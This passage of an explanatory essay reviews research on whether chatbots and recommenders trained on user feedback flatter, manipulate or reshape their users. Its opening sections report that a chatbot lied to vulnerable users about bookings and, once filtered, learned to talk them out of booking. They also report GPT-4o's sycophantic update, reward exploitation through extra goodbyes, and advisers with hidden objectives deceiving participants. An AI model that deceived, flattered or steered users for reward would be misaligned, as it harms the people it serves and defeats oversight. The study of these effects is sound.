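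The remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned a subtler method, which was to persuade users that they didn't want to book.

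Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original.

The same training produced similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. However, all of these models date from 2024, and no real people took part in the experiments.

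### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.) OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

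The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the account does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' feedback. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

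OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The episode shows that a model can exploit people's existing liking for agreement, with some insincerity. OpenAI reported no measurements of what users wanted before and after the update, which was fully available for only a few days.

### What real ratings reward

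Meta's researchers ran a more controlled test on their own users, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025). They trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using this prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 280 extra hearts per million replies.

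The new model was more cheerful, but it also said goodbye too often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. In the training data, users had often added a heart when ending a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model exploited this existing habit and did not need to change users' preferences. The extra goodbyes may even have worked against the company, since a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could reduce engagement.

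Users also seem to give higher ratings to some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

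This shows that the incentive exists in real ratings, but not that Claude learned to act on it, since users who ask for validation may be both easier to mislead and more generous with ratings. Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual harm. They found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. They found no case in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it in the same conversation.

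People may not notice when a chatbot works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment concerns deception, but because the researchers gave the advisers their objective, it does not show that training on ratings would produce such deception.

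### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that user approval contributes less to sycophancy than the GPT-4o episode implies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On this evidence, the models learned most of their sycophancy by imitating text and example answers. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

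*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human judgements and found that people's preferred answers were more agreeable than the alternatives, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

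The researchers also tested 14 models on messages from invented users, each containing a claim that might need correcting. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, even without further training.

Training on user ratings can strengthen a tendency a model already has. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbots in 2023. They invited 530 of those people to compare the result with the original model. Automated graders scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers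 controlled for reply length.

The increases are modest. But relationship-seeking matters here because another experiment varied it directly and measured what people wanted afterwards.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the warmth of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model claim feelings and show interest in a friendship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths. Participants talked to the chatbot about either personal matters or government policy for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people used it only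 once and answered further questions about a month later.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Users of the warm versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points on average, and that gap widened over the month. At the end of the month, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). After a single session, that difference was 1.3 points, which could easily have been chance.

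The rise in future demand is evidence that people's wants changed, but they enjoyed the warm chatbot less over time, so the change did not make them easier to please. Whether this helps an optimiser depends on its reward. A system scored on the average rating of a conversation would do worse with these users by the fourth week, while one scored on how often people return might do better.

Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They found no benefit to emotional or social health from the warm versions.

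The main comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so part of the difference could come from cold versions putting people off companionship. The behavioural evidence is also weaker than the survey evidence. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Averaged across strengths, the warm versions produced no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

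A moderate level of warmth produced the highest ratings and the greatest demand for future companionship. Training on ratings from single conversations could therefore favour a level of warmth that leaves people wanting more, even though the reward does not include that later demand. This would be a side effect of pleasing people today, much like the drift that myopic recommenders cause in simulations. The researchers did not test whether training has this effect, because they set the warmth themselves.

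### Choosing an AI after talking to one

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis covered 944 people.

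Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. According to the paper's counts, about 68% of the AI group had chosen an AI to begin with, so their preference barely moved. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough, because the earlier question concerned one remembered experience and the later one concerned future experiences, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. They had found their listeners less judgemental than they expected.

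The month-long study gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues ran it with OpenAI, and the final sample was 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after this period, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

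Random assignment to topics makes these figures more convincing.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics didn't change, although it should have if people were just getting used to chatbots or if opinion in general was moving towards AI. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, but the amount of validation wasn't randomised, so people already drawn to AI may have invited more of it.

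The study has two other weaknesses. It began with 2,539 people, and the researchers excluded or lost most of them, often because they had missed daily tasks or surveys. It also relied on what people said they would do and did not track whom they actually turned to.

Some of the change may come from people learning what an AI offers, an objection Freitas-Groff also raised about recommenders. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Someone who chooses an AI for that reason may want the same kind of support as before. This explanation fits the experiment with warm chatbots less well, because people's demand rose while their enjoyment fell.

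### Why most people can still report no change

The participants in PRISM-X had written short statements in November 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements again in September 2025, 92.0% of the 530 agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

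This is compatible with the month-long study, partly because the questions differ. People can change their minds about when to use a chatbot without changing their minds about how it should behave. For example, a man who asked for honest and concise answers in 2023 may still want them in 2025, although he now tells a chatbot about his marriage.

In the month-long study, the net increase of 6.5 percentage points in people choosing an AI could have come from as few as 64 of the 981 participants, with the rest keeping their preferences. An average shift of 5.8 points on a 100-point scale also needn't mean that anyone would disown a statement written two years earlier.

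Showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree is also a lenient test. When participants could edit their statements, 46.8% did, although most edits were small. Requests for personalised guidance were the only theme to increase significantly, from 42.2% to 49.8% of statements. Because the study had no comparison group that avoided AI, the 92% figure can't show whether using chatbots affected these wishes.

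Nobody in these human studies trained a chatbot to cause the shift. Kirk and colleagues chose how warm to make each version, while Shi and colleagues used existing models and did not compare them with versions trained on a different reward. To find out whether training can produce the shift, researchers would have to reward one chatbot for what its users do weeks later and another only for immediate ratings, then compare what their users want.

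Companies have a reason to train chatbots on longer-term outcomes, since this should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Han and colleagues also suggest training on whether users come back, though they warn that such distant outcomes are harder to predict than heart reactions. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem about changing reward functions implies that a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a chatbot to change the user.

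## Experiments on real people and their feeds

The best test of a recommender would also be to compare a system trained on later reward with one trained only on immediate reward. Google has run live tests of long-horizon training on YouTube, but nobody seems to have published a test that also measured what users wanted before and after. Other researchers have changed what people see and then measured their opinions, their use of the platform, or both.

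### What a decisive test would measure

Suppose a company randomly assigns some users to its recommender for six months and others to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. By the end, the recommender's users click on 30% of posts and the others click on 20%. The recommender may have changed its users, or it may just choose better posts. To find out, the company could move the chronological group to the recommender and see how often they click then. Write E(u, f) for the click rate of group u on feed f, where r stands for the recommender and c for the chronological feed. Then

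E(r, r) − E(c, c) = [E(r, r) − E(c, r)] + [E(c, r) − E(c, c)]

The right-hand bracket is the gain from showing the same people different posts. The left-hand bracket is the gain from users' previous six months with the recommender. If the chronological group clicks on 28% of posts after the move, better posts account for 8 of the 10 points and the difference between the groups accounts for 2.

Those 2 points could still mislead. The recommender has six months of clicks from one group and hardly any from the other, so it would serve the first group better even if nobody's tastes had changed. The company could instead show both groups the same posts, chosen without using anyone's history. It would then have to compare clicks topic by topic, since someone who has become partisan may click no more often than before on an even mix of posts.

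The test also needs to measure people's preferences before the trial, at the end, and some weeks after the company removes the feed. If a change disappears once the feed is gone, it was probably a passing reaction, although it may have increased clicks on recommendations while it lasted.

Wants are hard to measure because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, asking people about their preferences can help create them. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines a lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. Asking both groups the same questions largely deals with this problem. The choice of questions also matters, since a survey about party loyalty could easily miss a new appetite for political videos. Kanwal and Tran distinguish such short-term wants from goals, identity and values.

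A lasting change in users' preferences that raised clicks could still be a side effect of serving people well. To show that training had favoured the change, the company would need another group of users, whose recommender was trained the same way but without credit for clicks from users whose preferences had changed. Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with simulated readers.

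### Displayed ratings and the 2020 election

In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published laboratory experiments in which people rated things such as television programmes and jokes after seeing what looked like a recommender's prediction of their rating. The researchers had manipulated these predictions, and people who saw a higher number tended to give a higher rating, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

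Ratings are also the data a recommender learns from. If someone who would have given a joke three stars sees a prediction of four and gives three and a half, the system's error falls from one star to half a star, even if they enjoyed the joke no more than they would have otherwise. People's behaviour did move towards a prediction here, but the researchers chose the predictions, and a rating given moments after seeing one is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste.

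Much larger trials took place around the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for about three months. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

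The drop in use shows that the algorithm had been choosing more engaging posts. The researchers compared the two groups while they were on different feeds, so the result doesn't show whether years of those posts had made anyone easier to engage.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from a list of four. For some participants, two of the four options took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others three did. People could watch up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23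 minutes.

Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. People choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. If three of the four options match the last video, a random chooser who starts on one side has a 75% chance of choosing a video from that side at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% at the next three. The average over the four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% for balanced options.

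Opinions barely moved. The researchers scored people from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) a week before the session and again straight after it. Slanted recommendations had a significant effect in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. They moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. A shift of 0.03 would result if 12% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

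These small numbers are informative because each experiment could reliably detect a shift of between 0.02 and 0.04. The videos could also persuade people, since which video moderates saw first had a clear effect on them. The fourth experiment removed participants' choice of videos and showed some of them a sequence of increasingly extreme ones, but the researchers still found little change overall. They had to construct those sequences themselves because YouTube's recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next.

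The results suggest that slanted recommendations increase viewing time when they suit people's existing tastes. In one experiment, they added 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video. In another, they reduced viewing time by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative one. Liu and colleagues suggest that their moderates may have leaned liberal. A recommender could exploit this pattern without changing anyone's preferences.

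### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered people's real feeds on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

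The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feed in one experiment (727 people) and inserted extra ones in another (529 people). Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as they were.

People rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties, according to Stanford's (2025) announcement of the version of the study published in *Science*.

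Feelings changed by about the same amount in both experiments, which is a little puzzling because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one and raised it by only 23% in the other. However, the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects may differ a lot. Nobody knows how long the effects lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the trial. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not significantly in the final survey.

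The evidence on engagement is less settled. The 2024 version found no significant effects, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect was probably small, but their estimates don't rule out a large one. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in the control group, and liked 5.46%, against 4.48%. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula that gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. With those weights, likes and shares would add up to a score of 0.162 per post instead of 0.097, an increase of two-thirds. The differences could be due to chance, but a platform would want to know whether they were real.

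ScienceBlog and The Decoder report that, in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. X therefore seems to gain something from showing hostile posts. The differences could come entirely from what was on the screen, not from any change in people's preferences, since the groups never saw the same feed after the trial.

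*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's own engagement-based ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse. Together with Piccardi and colleagues' result, this suggests that ranking for engagement makes people colder towards their opponents. The ranking would benefit from that coldness only if colder people also engaged more with what it showed them next, which neither study tested.

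### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm instead of a modified feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the study, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of turning the algorithm on separately from those of turning it off.

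The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Positive numbers for the political measures mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
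| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on significantly changed every outcome in the table except the last, while turning it off changed none of them significantly. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

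Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to how people responded to the algorithm's suggestions. Those who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and following an account also brings its posts into the chronological feed. By the end, conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of the posts in these users' chronological feeds, compared with 15% for those who had never switched. People who had the algorithm turned off kept following the same accounts, which preserved much of the algorithm's influence.

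This is good evidence that a feed can have lasting effects, but it combines results from two groups of people. Nobody went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, so the experiment did not measure whether the new opinions would outlast the algorithm. The groups also differed to begin with, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but say that traits such as a desire for control could still explain some of the asymmetry.

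The new follows are also the closest thing in these experiments to a change in users that could raise a recommender's engagement, since people probably engage more with accounts they have chosen. But Freitas-Groff's objection applies here too. Some of these users may always have liked conservative commentary and only now found a good source of it. The 0.14 gain in engagement also comes from comparing people on different feeds, so it includes any gain from showing more popular posts. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one.

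The pattern fits poorly with Russell's claim that algorithms make people politically extreme to make them predictable. Partisanship and hostility did not change, and views shifted in only one direction. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, including Democrats, although Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, so the shift may result partly from decisions at X as well as from the pursuit of engagement.

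### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most of them under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one reminder had appeared in the user's feed.

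*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the campaign group. During the campaign week, that group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. After the ranking boost ended, the campaign group's overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

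Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people so few celebrity videos that it had little chance to learn they liked them. On this account, the reminders, which were meant to reduce late-night use, supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then changed what it served in a way that encouraged late-night use.

Two results support this. The recommender's changes favoured categories that celebrity fans had also tended to watch before the campaign. People spent the same amount of time as before on live broadcasts, which the video recommender doesn't control, so they hadn't simply grown fonder of the app.

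Other results fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. The feed may have changed partly because users were staying up later and watching more gaming videos. Luo and colleagues report that the recommender adjusted most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences are not statistically significant.

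The effect is also surprisingly large. About 18% of the campaign group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the extra 16% who saw one, their late-night use rose by 93%, which is a lot to attribute to one short video and its consequences.

Unlike in the experiments on X, the researchers here kept measuring engagement for eight weeks after the intervention stopped. They didn't ask people what they wanted, before or after. Their explanation is that the recommender learned about tastes people already had, so engagement may have risen without any change in what people wanted. The recommender also kept running throughout, so the lasting increase shows how long the new recommendations worked, not how long any change in people would persist without them.

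The platform could benefit from this loop without a long-horizon algorithm. If it had chosen between versions of the app by total use, it would have kept the sleep reminders.

### Why null results do not refute the incentive

If recommenders routinely transformed people's politics within a few weeks, the experiments that found little change in attitudes were large enough that they would probably have detected it. They are much weaker evidence about slow changes. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, acknowledges practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. If each slanted session moved people's opinions by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest shift that the later experiments could reliably detect, and those shifts added up, 40 sessions would move opinions by 0.2.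 The shifts may not add up, since people forget and get bored, but a 23-minute session can't show whether they do.

Opinions on current issues changed in seven weeks, but the University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that political identities may take far longer.

The 2020 trials had another problem, which the results from X make more serious. Most people in such a trial have used the algorithm for years. If it has changed them, the trial compares two groups it has already changed, and finds a difference only if some of the people who had it turned off change back within three months.

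A trial also changes the feeds of only a small number of users, so politicians and journalists still write posts that suit the old algorithm, and friends still share them. If a company changed everybody's feed at once, people would start to post differently, and the effect on opinions could be larger or smaller than the trial found. Luo and colleagues describe a related problem in their own experiment. The platform trains its recommender on everyone's behaviour, so the campaign group's behaviour could also have changed the control group's recommendations, which would make the measured effect too small.

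Averages can also hide changes in a few people. If a feed made 2% of its users 20 degrees colder towards the other party and left the rest alone, the average would fall by 0.4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiments to detect shifts of 2 degrees or more.

Even if a trial covered everyone for years and found no effect at all, it would show only that a particular recommender had not changed people. Changing them might still have helped that recommender score better on its objective.

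### Why positive results do not confirm it

An attitude can change without affecting an optimiser's reward. For example, someone who switches to X's algorithmic feed might come to distrust the Ukrainian president but still click on one in five posts about the war, as they did before. A system that counts only clicks would get the same reward. If the system also counts shares, its reward could even fall if the person used to share posts in support of Ukraine and now shares nothing.

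Researchers also chose the changes in several of these experiments. Liu and colleagues set the slant, and Piccardi and colleagues decided which posts to move. Some of the experiments showed that such feeds can influence people and others showed little influence, but no optimiser had selected the feeds for their effects on users.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to a working feed. It combines simulations with experiments on hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed in response to what participants did. Rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings both increased extremism and polarisation. This is evidence that the feedback loop can operate with real people. But it doesn't show that any system accepted fewer clicks now in order to change people in ways that would bring more later,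 because a ranking that promotes whatever gets a response can feed such a loop while counting only immediate reward.

### Whether anyone has measured predictability

None of these field experiments measured whether users became more predictable, and no other published one seems to have either. That leaves the most distinctive part of Russell's argument untested on real feeds. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the anchoring experiments, in which people's ratings moved towards a displayed prediction, but they tested single ratings rather than a person's behaviour over time.

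The closest field measure is the share of recommended videos that people watched in the Chinese experiment. This share rose in almost every category during the campaign and afterwards. In the campaign week, the number of games videos recommended rose by 7.3% and the number watched rose by 10.0%, so the share watched rose by about 2.5%.

A higher share of videos watched means the users were easier to satisfy or the recommender had got better at satisfying them. It doesn't mean the users were easier to predict. The platform's typical user watches about 30% of recommended videos for at least five seconds, so someone who always guessed "skip" would be right about 70% of the time, and less often if that share rose.

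Researchers could measure predictability by giving people from both groups the same lists of posts at the end of a trial. They would then train a new prediction model for each group, using equal amounts of data, and compare the models' errors on choices left out of the training data. A model trained before the trial would not work, because it would make poor predictions for anyone whose tastes had changed, even if their new tastes were simpler. Piccardi and colleagues' extension already lets outsiders reorder a feed and record what people do with it, so a test like this may not need a platform's permission.

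## Whether Heidegger predicted the technical result

Nobody has shown that real feeds make people more predictable, but simulated recommenders have learned to change simulated users in ways that raise the recommenders' scores. Readers who know *The Question Concerning Technology* may feel that Heidegger already said this in the 1950s.

The technical result is that training can produce a system that changes its users because the changed users bring it more reward, which is a narrower claim than "algorithms change people". This happens only if the system's outputs can change people, if changing them increases reward, and if training credits the system with what they do afterwards. When researchers removed one of these conditions, the learned effect usually shrank or disappeared.

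### What would count as a prediction

Heidegger predicted the technical result only if he described it before the researchers did, and specifically enough that he could have been wrong. He deserves less credit if everybody was saying it at the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, explains why being specific matters:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

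Suppose a farmer claims to have a method for forecasting rain and predicts rain on Tuesday. If the method works, the chance of rain that day is 90%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, the usual rate in that town. Rain on Tuesday therefore multiplies by nine the odds that the method works. If the farmer had said only that it might or might not rain, rain would have been equally likely whether or not the method worked, so it would be no evidence for the method.

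When a claim was made and whether it was already common knowledge affect who deserves credit for the prediction, but not the evidence that the claim is true. A farmer who reads out the newspaper's forecast for Tuesday may well be right, but the meteorologists deserve the credit for predicting the weather.

A broad theory of society can meet this standard if somebody draws a testable consequence from it. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) does this with what Zuboff calls the "prediction imperative", the pressure on companies to make behaviour easier to forecast. If companies respond to that pressure, Amazon's book recommendations should have made it harder over the years for customers to change their preferences. The paper estimates this difficulty with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, and the hypothesis fails if the barrier stayed level or fell. Nobody seems to have drawn a comparable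 consequence from Heidegger.

### Four differences between the accounts

| | Heidegger | The technical papers |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How things and people show up | A variable that governs what a user picks |
| What drives the change | No agent | An objective and a training method |
| Its direction | Towards availability for further use | Towards higher reward |
| Whether design can prevent it | No | Partly, in simulations |

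The disagreement about what changes matters most, because a person's preferences can change without changing how they see the world, and vice versa. A gardener who becomes a football fan may see the world much as before. A woman who starts to post photographs of her walks may come to see the wood as material for posts, though she takes the same path and would still choose it over any other. A survey of her preferences would not detect this change, which is the kind Heidegger writes about.

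Heidegger became more emphatic with age that humans do not drive the change. In the *Seminar in Le Thor 1969* he says that man does not hold technology in his hand but "is its plaything", and *Four Seminars* records him denying that enframing is in any way the product of human scheming. Krueger and colleagues, however, could turn their effect on by adding an outer loop to the training, and in their simplest test could mostly turn it off by moving the learners around.

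For Heidegger, stock is both available and interchangeable. In the Bremen lectures he says that under ordering "Everything counts as equal". A user who clicks reliably is in some sense available, but Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender made its users less alike, by pushing left-wing and right-wing users further towards their own sides. A partisan who ignores everything except partisan videos gives the feed more clicks and is less useful for anything else. Users do remain interchangeable as sources of clicks, because one click counts as much as another, but this was equally true before the recommender changed anybody.

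Heidegger writes that "Human activity can never directly counter this danger". Carroll and colleagues reduced the changes in their simulated users with a penalty, and Farquhar and colleagues did so by changing what the outer loop scored. These findings would contradict Heidegger if he had meant that recommenders will inevitably change what people want, but they don't contradict him outright, because the danger he means is that people will lose every other way of seeing things.

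### The case that he foresaw it

Heidegger's remarks on cybernetics in the 1960s make a better case that he predicted the result than the more obvious passage about the forester, in which the press makes opinion "available on demand". *Heidegger ante la era de la cibernética (inteligencia artificial)* (Sanguineti, 2026) collects these remarks. In a 1962 lecture on language, Heidegger quoted Wiener's definition of feedback. In a 1965 lecture honouring the psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger, he said that the human factor appears in cybernetic calculation as a disturbance, and that this gives rise to the idea of treating human freedom as something one can plan.

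Heidegger took this furthest in a lecture in Athens in April 1967, published in German in 1983. *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing* (Polt, 2015) translates and summarises parts of it. According to the lecture, cybernetics treats the relation between people and their world as a feedback loop in which human behaviour is still an unpredictable "disruptive factor". Planners try to compensate by arranging a world in which people live among institutions of their own making. People then stay "closed up in the sphere of possibilities" calculated by and for them.

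Heidegger's 1965 lecture is much nearer to the technical work than anything in the 1954 essay. He describes a loop with a person inside it, a reason to want that person to be predictable, and a way to make people predictable by limiting their options instead of forcing them. Evans and Kasirzadeh similarly treat the user as part of the environment that the recommender acts on, and the user can click only on what the recommender offers. Sanguineti finds Heidegger's foresight astonishing, and writes that one could replace "cybernetics" with "artificial intelligence" throughout the lecture without changing its sense.

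Sanguineti means that as praise, but it also suggests that very little in the lecture depends on what the machines do. If a claim applies equally well to a thermostat, a chess program and a recommender, we can't use it to predict which of them will change its users.

Heidegger wasn't first, either. He was quoting from the German translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the book in which Wiener discusses Dubarle's governing machine. In his review, published eleven months before the Bremen lectures, Dubarle had already explained why rulers might want people to be easier to forecast. The idea that newspapers produce opinion to order goes back at least to 1922, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about "the manufacture of consent".

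Another problem is that Heidegger's ideas resemble the researchers' assumptions, not their findings. Before training anything, Evans and Kasirzadeh decided to represent a user as three probabilities of clicking and to let some articles change them. They then found that Q-learning would exploit this. It is fair to say that Heidegger anticipated the habit of describing people in such terms, but he would have been just as right about that if the recommender had not changed anyone's probabilities.

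Carroll and colleagues' simulations support the same point. All four of their recommenders treated users as quantities to be acted on, so Heidegger's description fits them equally well. But they differed widely in how well they served users' original preferences, and a trait they all shared can't explain that difference.

The Athens lecture contains one fairly specific idea, that systems of control work better when people are predictable, but this corresponds to the part of Russell's argument that nobody has tested on a real feed. Even in theory, the idea applies more clearly to recommenders scored on accuracy than to those scored on clicks.

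### The case that he did not

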